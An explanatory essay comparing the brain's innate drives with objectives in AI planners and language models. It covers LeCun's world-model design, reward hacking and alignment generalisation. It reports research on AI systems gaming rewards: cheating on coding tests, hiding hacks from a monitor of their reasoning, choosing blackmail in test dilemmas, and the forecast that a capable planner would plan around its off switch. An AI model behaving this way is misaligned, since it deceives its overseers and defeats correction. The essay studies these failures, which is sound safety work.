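The patients probably still have their innate drives. A retired policeman with striatal damage never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, but ate what people gave him. His hypothalamus was probably still detecting the shortage. The grip experiment showed a missing response to money, whose value people have to learn. Learned and innate values seem to need the same route through the basal ganglia to affect what a person does, so damage to that route can't show which normally has more influence.

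## AI designs that pair a capable planner with a simple objective

The patients who had lost their initiative could still reason when someone gave them a problem. Similarly, a program that can only predict the results of actions has no basis for choosing among them. Engineers therefore add an objective, a rule that scores the predicted results. The objective can be far simpler than the planner. In one robot that Meta's researchers built, the predictor has about 300 million adjustable parameters and the objective is a single line of arithmetic.

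### Predict, score and search

In such a system, a world model predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and a possible action. A cost rule then gives each predicted state a number, and lower numbers are better. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) The planner tries out sequences of actions inside the model and looks for the one with the lowest total:

$s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t), \qquad F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$

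Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $C$ is the cost rule, and $T$ is the number of steps the system looks ahead.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a parcel. Each step before delivery adds a penalty of 1, and a step on a wet floor adds another 5. One corridor is wet, and the other is dry but one step longer.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
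| Wet corridor | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dry corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The robot takes the dry corridor. If someone lowers the penalty for wet floors to 0.5, the wet corridor's total penalty falls to only 1.5 and the robot switches to it at once, without learning anything new about floors. The sodium-deprived rats that rushed to the salt lever changed their behaviour just as abruptly.

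If the robot looked only two steps ahead, the dry corridor and waiting would both carry a penalty of 2, and it would have no reason to move. A learned estimate of the remaining penalty would break the tie by adding 0 to the dry corridor, because the parcel is about to arrive, and 2 to waiting, because the whole trip still lies ahead. Engineers call the part that makes this estimate a critic, and it does the same job as value in the theory of dopamine.

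Robots usually carry out only the first action of the best plan, then look again and replan. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) points out that this approach is attractive in practice because the same world model can serve new tasks without retraining.

### LeCun's proposal

The best-known design of this kind is in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which Yann LeCun published while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He says almost all its ideas are old and that he is proposing a way to combine them. The most complex part of the design is the world model, which predicts abstract features of the future and so can ignore irrelevant detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to predict what nearby cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside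 trees will be.

A module called the actor proposes actions in one of two ways. It can search for a plan with the world model, which is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. It can also use a reactive policy, a network that has learned to copy the results of earlier planning. The policy runs without the world model or the cost, so if the penalty for wet floors changed, a robot using it would keep taking the old corridor until someone retrained it, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

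The cost has a fixed part and a learned part:

$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$

Each $IC_i$ is an intrinsic cost, a drive that the designers write and no learning can alter. A robot might have a version of pain when it meets too much force, of hunger when its battery runs low, and of pleasure in human company. LeCun wants these costs to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Each $TC_j$ is part of the critic, which learns to predict later intrinsic costs. The system stores the states it passes through, together with their times and intrinsic costs. It then takes a past state $s_\tau$ and adjusts the critic to reduce

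$\left(IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\right)^2$

where $\delta$ is a delay. If the robot's battery often runs flat twenty minutes after it passes the last charger, the critic learns to give that moment a high cost, before the robot is "hungry" at all.

The configurator, which prepares the other modules for the task and sets subgoals, also sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. It can therefore cancel a drive's effect by setting its weight to 0, even though the drive itself is unchanged. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic costs could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails, and he would rather give the configurator more freedom over the critic. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals, which he calls the most mysterious part of the proposal.

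A fixed drive also needs a reliable input. LeCun's intrinsic costs act on states produced by the perception module and the world model, both of which learn. He suggests, for example, a drive that responds to joy in nearby people. Its designers would have to identify which of the system's learned features represent joy, and those features could change as the system kept learning. Byrnes thinks genes face the same difficulty with learned concepts in the brain.

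LeCun compares the parts of his design to brain regions, though he calls the comparisons somewhat speculative. He likens perception to the sensory cortex, the actor to premotor areas, the world model, critic and configurator to parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the short-term memory partly to the hippocampus. He likens the intrinsic cost to reward-related structures in the basal ganglia, among which he includes the amygdala. This last comparison is the weakest, because the striatum and amygdala learn a great deal and the intrinsic cost must stay fixed. The hypothalamus and brainstem would be a closer match. Placing the configurator in the prefrontal cortex also gives the cortex control over how much each drive counts, so the design draws as much on the idea that the cortex directs behavior as on the idea that it serves subcortical drives.

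### What researchers have built

The main working version of the planner is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for a model that predicts features of the future instead of pixels. The researchers trained one network on a large collection of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm. None of the robot footage came with rewards or labels to show which attempts had succeeded. To give the arm a task, they showed it a picture of the desired result, and the planner minimised

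$\mathcal{E} = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$

where $s$ is the arm's current position, $z$ and $z_g$ are the features of the current view and of the goal picture, and $P$ is the predicted view after the actions $a_{1:T}$. The double bars mean adding up all the differences, ignoring their signs. The planner sampled 800 candidate actions, kept the best, sampled again near those, and repeated this for ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action.

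In two laboratories absent from the training footage, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25% of trials. A planner that used a video-generating model took four minutes per action and never succeeded in picking up and placing either object.

However, the researchers themselves did much of what LeCun wants the configurator to do. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a set number of steps. It also had no critic or drives, and its only objective was to reduce the distance to the current picture.

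That distance can be a poor guide. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planner that divides an image into 256 patches, represents each by 1,280 numbers, and averages the squared differences over all of them. If a cup covers five patches, it accounts for about 2% of the numbers, and the table and wall account for most of the rest. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that a model's features can contain accurate information about the task that barely affects the distance. They improved planning by training the features so that distances between them correspond to differences that matter for the task.

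Other researchers have made the cost function more like a critic. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, shaped the features so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. This worked better than the standard approach, though only on simple control tasks. In *Progress-JEPA* (2026), Bai and Xiong learned a measure of progress from recordings of earlier attempts, which raised success in a two-room navigation task from 97.4% to 100%.

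*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) replaced the distance with the predictor's own training objective. The system adds noise to the features of the goal, and the predictor is used to restore them given a candidate action sequence. The more accurate the restoration, the more likely those actions are to lead to the goal. On a real robot arm, the system completed 85 of 100 trials when given a picture of the goal, compared with 60 for a hand-written distance. It completed 94 when given typed instructions. The system's objective depends on what the world model has learned, so it is no longer a simple rule outside the planner.

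LeCun's group has also begun to work on subgoals. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two 2026 papers by the group on hierarchical world models, which plan at more than one level of detail. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that the models don't produce a readable picture, so people can't easily inspect the futures these planners consider. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now pursuing world models at AMI Labs, a company with $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). So far this research has tested the world model and the planner much more than the drives. The robots have tasks to complete, but no drives resembling hunger or a liking for company.

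### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects something similar for a different reason. He thinks programmers will eventually build "brain-like AGI", artificial general intelligence that learns and plans by roughly the same methods as the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes these methods as a yet-to-be-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and plans with a world model. The source code would have a slot where programmers could put any reward function they liked. He expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he says it might take more or less time.

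LeCun's design belongs to the same family, but he considers it closer to engineering control theory than to reinforcement learning. His planner can apply the cost rule to any state it predicts. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside, and the agent learns what something is worth by trying it. Suppose the hospital robot could take a lift it has never used. LeCun's planner would predict the state of the lift's floor and apply the penalty for wetness. An agent of the kind Byrnes describes would rely mostly on what it had learned from past rewards in similar places, and the reward function would correct it afterwards.

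Byrnes also gives continual learning a larger role than it has in the robot planners built so far, which mostly learn first and plan afterwards. A brain-like AGI would keep changing its world model and desires while it ran, so inspecting it once would not show what its desires would be a month later.

His main evidence that such an AI is possible is his claim that the human brain already works this way. If he is right about the brain, that is strong evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence that engineers will reach general intelligence this way first.

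### Reward in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use an objective differently. A model first learns to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then have it write answers, score them, and adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a program that checks whether a calculation is right or a piece of code works. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

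$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ is the answer to a prompt $x$, $r$ is the answer's score, $b$ is the average score and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight. At first $\theta$ is 0, so the model is right half the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so $b$ is 0.5. With $\eta$ at 1, a right answer raises $\theta$ by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A wrong answer also raises it by 0.25, because making the wrong answer less likely makes the right one more likely. After one attempt, the model is right about 56% of the time.

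When people use the finished model, there is usually no $r$. The model writes its answer or plan with the weights that training produced, and no separate rule scores the plan before the model acts on it. The objective therefore exerts only one of the four kinds of control, teaching. Users now specify the goal of a particular job with a sentence in the prompt, although LeCun wrote in 2022 that specifying a goal dynamically was essentially impossible in such models.

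A developer can add a form of releasing by having a model write ten solutions and returning only the one that a scoring model rates highest. A language model can also criticise its own plan before carrying it out, but then the same network produces both the plan and the judgement.

Byrnes considers language models a profoundly different class of algorithm from brain-like AGI because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. The more a model learns from reward, the less this description fits it, so the difference is probably one of degree.

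Agents that learn by reinforcement from the start can resemble either kind of system. A simple game-playing agent learns which move to make in each position, and after training it can play without any reward. MuZero instead searches through possible futures before each move and scores them with learned predictions of reward and value. It learned those predictions from real rewards, but the search uses only the predictions. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its world model mainly to generate imagined experience to learn from, and then acts without searching.

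### Four questions about the objective

| | Brain | Planner with a separate objective | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the objective act? | During learning and at the moment of choice | Whenever the system plans | Mostly in training |
| Can it change? | Rewards change with bodily needs; the innate rules probably change much less | Designers fix the drives, but goals and weights can vary | Developers can change it between rounds of training |
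| Does it understand what it scores? | Innate circuits understand little and depend on learned predictors | A distance understands very little; a critic can learn more | Anything from an answer checker to another language model |
| Can the planner affect it? | Yes, through expectations and direct connections | It determines which futures get a score, and a configurator could change the weights | In training, through the answers it writes |

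Developers could delete a language model's scoring program after training without users noticing, but Meta's robot needs its distance rule to choose each move. The brain seems to need its objective both for learning and, as the salt experiment suggests, when it makes a choice. In this respect, a planner with a critic is the closer match to the brain, because its objective both trains the critic and scores its plans.

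An objective can stay fixed while the rewards it gives change, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. LeCun's immutable costs could work the same way, making a charger attractive only when the battery is low. In Meta's robot, by contrast, people replace the goal picture for every task. In a language model, the prompt changes the task but not the reward that shaped the weights.

Some AI objectives are complex. A scoring model built from a language model may represent debt or embarrassment in as much detail as the model it scores, whereas the hypothalamus, on Byrnes's theory, represents neither, and Meta's distance rule doesn't represent even a cup. The comparison with the brain therefore fits some language models poorly, because the scoring model that trains them is about as sophisticated as they are.

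The cortex can strengthen or restrain a drive, and a person can also decide to take a drug that reduces their appetite. LeCun's planner can't rewrite the intrinsic costs, but it searches for states that score well, and some of them may not be what the designers wanted. This problem is known as reward hacking. A language model influences its own training through the answers it generates, because only those answers can be rewarded. If it solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts and its developers sample a hundred, they will usually find no success to reinforce.

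## What the brain comparison supports in AI design

The brain seems to offer some reassurance about reward hacking. The hopeful argument is roughly that a simpler system in the brain steers a more capable one, and does so stably, since even very clever people go on eating, sleeping and caring about their friends. Engineers could copy this arrangement and use a simple objective to keep a capable planner in line, even one much cleverer than the people who wrote the objective.

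Marblestone makes a similar but more cautious argument in Asterisk. He hopes that understanding how the brain steers its own learning will help engineers give AI systems prosocial motives, but he warns that even a perfect understanding might not carry over to a superintelligence.

### A long objective, tuned to its learner

The brain's steering system is small, but its objective is long and detailed. Chen and Macosko compare it with the chess program AlphaZero, whose entire reward function gives 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The human equivalent relies on hundreds of specialised groups of cells. The brain therefore shows that a detailed objective can steer a learner, but it is poor evidence that a one-line formula could do the same.

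The brain's objective also works throughout life, unlike a language model's reward, and its priorities shift with puberty, body fat and social rank. Byrnes thinks the reward function would matter even more in an AI that kept learning after its release. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he compares the AI's developers to parents, who can often shape a child's behaviour at home. Once grown and living in a distant city, the child may settle into quite different habits that suit life there. Developers can choose the training environment but not what the AI encounters after release, so the reward function would have to keep producing good behaviour in situations nobody had tested.

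Innate drives and the brains they steer evolved together. Animals whose drives served them badly left few descendants, so today's drives are what remained after an enormous number of failures. AI developers do something similar on a small scale when they train a system, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and then fail suddenly, because a system that plans well enough will plan around the off switch as it would any other obstacle. Evolution continued when individual animals died, but the developers of such a system might not get a second attempt.

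Even well-tested drives depend on familiar surroundings. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the migration has stopped matching the plants' growth. Chen and Macosko think the human appetite for calorie-dense food has gone wrong in much the same way, and they compare the result to reward hacking in AI. Their account therefore counts against the premise that the arrangement is stable.

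### Contraception and the question of whose aims

Whether the brain's arrangement counts as a success depends on whose aims it should serve. Evolution has no intentions, but drives spread when they lead to descendants, so descendants are the nearest thing to a designer's aim. The steering subsystem doesn't reward having descendants as such. Marblestone points out that this reward would come far too late for an animal to learn from it. Instead, evolution produced intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and sex. People then invented contraception, which lets them have the reward of sex without the descendants. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to fewer than 2.5, partly because of contraception.

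A designer who wanted descendants would see this as a planner satisfying the letter of its objective but not its intent. Nothing has gone wrong by the hypothalamus's own rules, but that standard is too easy to meet, since a boat-racing program that maximises the wrong score also follows its own rules perfectly.

A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that many people still want children for their own sake, and that friendship and parental love have survived cities, money and the internet. This is probably the best evidence that innate drives can produce robust goals. But nobody chose those goals in advance. AI developers want a particular outcome, and no outside supervisor designed the brain's steering system to produce one.

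Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a different example, the strong influence a baby has over its far more intelligent and powerful mother. According to Marblestone, the maternal instinct behind this influence has made Hinton more optimistic about aligning AI. Marblestone admits that the idea sounds wacky but thinks it could become a research programme.

The example does show that intelligence need not make someone indifferent to the weak. But the baby's cry works because its mother's brain already contains drives that respond to it. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that coordinate parenting. Evolution favoured such drives because a baby carries its mother's genes. No comparable process favours AI systems that look after people. The market favours systems that customers like, whether or not those systems look after people.

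Parental drives also respond to cues that others can imitate. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick begs so convincingly. Parents also override their children's wishes, as when a loving mother holds her screaming baby still for a vaccination. If developers copied this arrangement successfully, they would get an AI that looked after people as it thought best and gave them almost no say in their own care.

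### Why the best-scoring plan is usually overrated

The pessimistic argument is that a better planner considers more plans, and some of the extra ones will meet the stated objective without doing what its designers meant. Byrnes doubts that designers can have the benefits of a clever planner without this risk, because a planner that can find the unexpected solutions they want can also find loopholes they didn't foresee.

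A small calculation shows how the problem grows. Suppose that a plan's score $S$ is its true worth $W$ plus an error $E$:

$S = W + E$

Worth and error are independent. Each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The planner generates $n$ plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. Because worth and error vary equally, error makes up half of the winner's score on average. If $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, the best score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, and half of that is error:

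$\text{average overrating} = \dfrac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$

With 10 plans, $m_n$ is 1.54, so the winning plan's score is too high by about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, $m_n$ is 3.24, and the winning score is too high by about 2.3.

The winning plan is worth only half its score, but the designers are still better off with more search because the winner's true worth also rises, from 1.1 to 2.3.

Rare, large errors change this. Suppose the score is exactly right, except that one plan in a thousand gets 10 points it doesn't deserve.

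| Plans considered | True worth of winner, ordinary errors | Overrating, ordinary errors | True worth of winner, rare large errors | Overrating, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 10.0 |

The score with the rare flaw is the better guide when the search covers up to 100 plans. With 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that the flaw affects at least one. An affected plan almost always gets the highest score, because the best of the other plans scores only about 3.2. Apart from the flaw, the affected plan is a random one, so the larger search makes the outcome worse.

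The rare errors have only a tenth of the variance of the ordinary ones. Designers who tested both scores on a few dozen typical plans would probably choose the flawed one. An objective can therefore look very accurate in testing and still fail when a strong planner uses it.

These figures assume that errors are unrelated to a plan's worth. If flawed plans tend to be harmful, for instance because they involve blocking a sensor, the outcome is worse than in the table. Real planners also don't choose plans at random. The planner for Meta's robot arm searched repeatedly near its best candidates, and this kind of search can converge on a flaw. But similar plans often share errors, so a thousand small variations on one plan may contain no new flaw.

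Limited search may explain part of the brain's apparent stability. One person usually thinks of a few options before acting, so their cortex puts little pressure on their drives. Companies such as food manufacturers and app designers search much harder, and can try thousands of versions and keep the ones people find hardest to resist. Chen and Macosko give processed sugar and social media as examples of stimuli that hijack human drives.

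### Reward hacking in recent AI systems

The boat-racing program, a famous real case of reward hacking, earned more points by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns this problem and several like it into text puzzles for language models. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score that records whether the model did what the designers intended.

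In one puzzle, the shortest route runs through a hazardous area. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 28 on the visible reward but only 13 on the hidden score, each out of about 40. In the boat race, it stepped on and off the same arrow instead of going round the course. A version of the Chinese model Qwen that reasons at length completed the laps, so better reasoning doesn't always mean more hacking.

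Some of these failures may have happened because the prompts didn't say what the goal was or what counted as unsafe. At least one apparent success was accidental. The same Qwen model scored well on a test of whether it resists interruption only because it mistook the off switch for something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, and the gap between the two scores widened. They think these models settled on a rewarding strategy too early and never discovered the safe one. The pessimistic argument doesn't predict this kind of failure, which comes from too little search.

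Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of separate bugs, partly because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

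Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with a Meta model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail. The model could still pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to do this were cheating almost every time by the end of training. They also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where a trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

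Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider damage. They still learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, speaking well of reward hacking, defending the view in debates and judging its own cheating more kindly. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a bad guide to how further training will affect it.

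The wider effect doesn't always occur. Other researchers have trained models to cheat on a broad range of coding tasks and found almost no bad behaviour outside situations with a score to win. Nobody yet knows whether the difference comes from the models, the tasks or how the models first learned about cheating.

An obvious remedy is to penalise the hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solutions that looked like hacks became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If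 the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In Byrnes's model of the brain, thoughts that score badly vanish, which creates a similar pressure. If he is right, people will sometimes stop thinking about an unpleasant reason for doing something but keep doing it, which is a familiar human failing.

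### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

If developers can't write down everything they want, they have to hope that a model will extend what it learns in training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's model Claude does this. They placed it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means such as blackmail. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of them.

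The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But these models did no better on a broader set of tests, so good results on the dilemmas had become a less reliable sign of good behaviour in general.

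Training worked better with examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These examples looked much less like the test, yet they brought the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour returned to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

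Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples rather than to earn rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues say that rewards had similar effects. The results somewhat support the hope that a modest amount of training can shape behaviour widely. But the researchers found the successful method by trying many versions, and no simple feature of the objective guaranteed that it would work.

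Seven months later, the same company gave a gloomier assessment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to catch a model that has learned something its developers didn't intend.

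### Reward and what a learner comes to want

People who make either the hopeful or the pessimistic argument tend to assume that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged this assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. When developers train a language model, for example, reward reinforces whatever computation led to an answer, but nothing in the training formula gives the model the goal of getting reward.

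Suppose a household robot gets a reward each time it puts a cup in the dishwasher. It could come to want clean cups, an empty table, a pleased owner or the reward itself. All four goals would produce the same behaviour in training, but different behaviour if the owner went on holiday and left the reward button within the robot's reach. People, too, need not want reward itself. Most know that heroin would feel extremely good, but have never taken it and want nothing to do with it.

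Jose and Stastny's experiment supports Turner. Two groups of models that differed only in their instructions got the same reward for the same cheating, but only one group became worse in other situations. The reward alone therefore could not have determined what the models learned.

If Turner is right, a capable learner may not try to exploit loopholes in its reward, which weakens the pessimistic argument. But the hopeful argument would be weaker too, because a good reward doesn't guarantee a good goal, and a goal shaped by reward may persist after the reward changes.

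The main objection is that reward can become a goal, especially for a learner that understands how people are grading it. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Turner's argument is also much weaker for a planner like LeCun's, which is designed to search for a high score. The brain may be a mixture of reward-trained learner and planner.

### Copying human social drives

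Byrnes wants researchers to reverse-engineer the social instincts that make people care about one another and to build something similar into AI. He thinks the wrong reward function would make a brain-like AI callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says nobody knows what the right one is. He therefore also wants researchers to develop a field of "reward function design". He complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always been more interested in how to maximise a reward than in what the reward should be.

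*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting by working backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, by comparing brains with artificial networks trained on known tasks, or by comparing related species. Marblestone likes the last idea because two similar animals with different social instincts might differ in only a few steering circuits.

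The proposal has an advantage over a rule such as "maximise human happiness", which requires engineers to find happiness among the system's learned concepts. On Byrnes's account, the brain avoids this problem by using innate signals and learned predictors.

But Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people with a full set of human social drives also wage war and favour their own families and political allies. They recommend copying only the useful parts, which could be difficult if the useful and harmful parts share a mechanism. In Byrnes's sketch of the social circuits, one signal determines whether another person's displeasure feels bad or good, so a faithful copy would be capable of spite as well as sympathy. Engineers could try holding the signal permanently at "friend", but that design has never been tested in any animal, so evolution's long record of trial and error would no longer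 be evidence for it.

Human kindness also developed among people who were roughly equal and needed one another. Powerful people often treat others worse when they no longer depend on them, and an AI far more capable than humans might not need them.

### Many opposing drives

Chen and Macosko suggest that AI alignment may be difficult because current objectives leave too much out. Animals, by contrast, evolved many opposing drives that check and balance one another. A hungry mouse goes out to look for food, but its fear of predators limits how far it goes.

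Averaging several scores can greatly reduce overrating if their errors are independent. In the example with ordinary errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans was overrated by 2.3. If the planner instead used the average of ten scores that measured the same worth with independent errors, the overrating would fall to 0.3. But averaging would not help if all ten scores shared the same flaw.

The brain has shared flaws of this kind. The electric current that made thirsty rats ignore water probably overpowered their thirst because it acted at a point where the effects of many drives come together. An AI with a hundred opposing objectives would have the same weakness if it added them into one number and something could tamper with that number. If the planner maximises this total, the weights on the objectives matter as much as the objectives themselves, and someone still has to choose those weights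 or design a system that learns them.

A stricter version would give some objectives a veto, so that success at other objectives could not make up for harm to these. This would be harder to exploit, but a planner with enough vetoes may be unable to do anything. The brain ranks its drives without getting stuck, but nobody knows its rules in enough detail to copy them.

### Set points and plans that are good enough

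An AI objective could have a set point, like the ones in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. A hospital robot with a set point of 50 boxes of gloves in stock would gain nothing by ordering 5,000.

The planner could also stop searching once it finds a good enough plan. If the score gives one plan in a thousand an undeserved 10 points, and the planner accepts the first plan that scores at least 2, it will look at about 42 plans on average and have about a 4% chance of accepting a flawed one. The accepted plan has an average true worth of about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the best-scoring of 1,000 plans. Having more plans available doesn't increase the risk, because the planner stops at the first one that scores high enough.

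This protection disappears when the task is hard. If a plan needs a score of 4 to be acceptable, about one honest plan in 32,000 qualifies, while one plan in a thousand qualifies because of the flaw. About 97% of the acceptable plans are then flawed. A planner that stops early is fairly safe for ordering gloves, but people want powerful AI mainly for problems that ordinary plans don't solve.

An agent with a set point also still has an incentive to maximise something. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, staying near the set points is the same task as maximising reward. The glove robot might keep recounting the boxes, guard the storeroom or resist a change to its target, because each slightly raises the chance that the stock stays at 50. Its designers could penalise effort so that it stops after a count or two, but they would have to foresee which kinds of effort to penalise.

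Byrnes discusses a related idea, an AI that cares about how it acts as well as what happens in the future. Humans have both kinds of preference. Someone may want to become rich and also want to keep a promise simply because they made it. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could have both too, though no one has worked out how to build one that does. An AI that didn't care about the future would be safer in some ways, but he expects it would achieve so little that a less careful company would soon overtake its makers.
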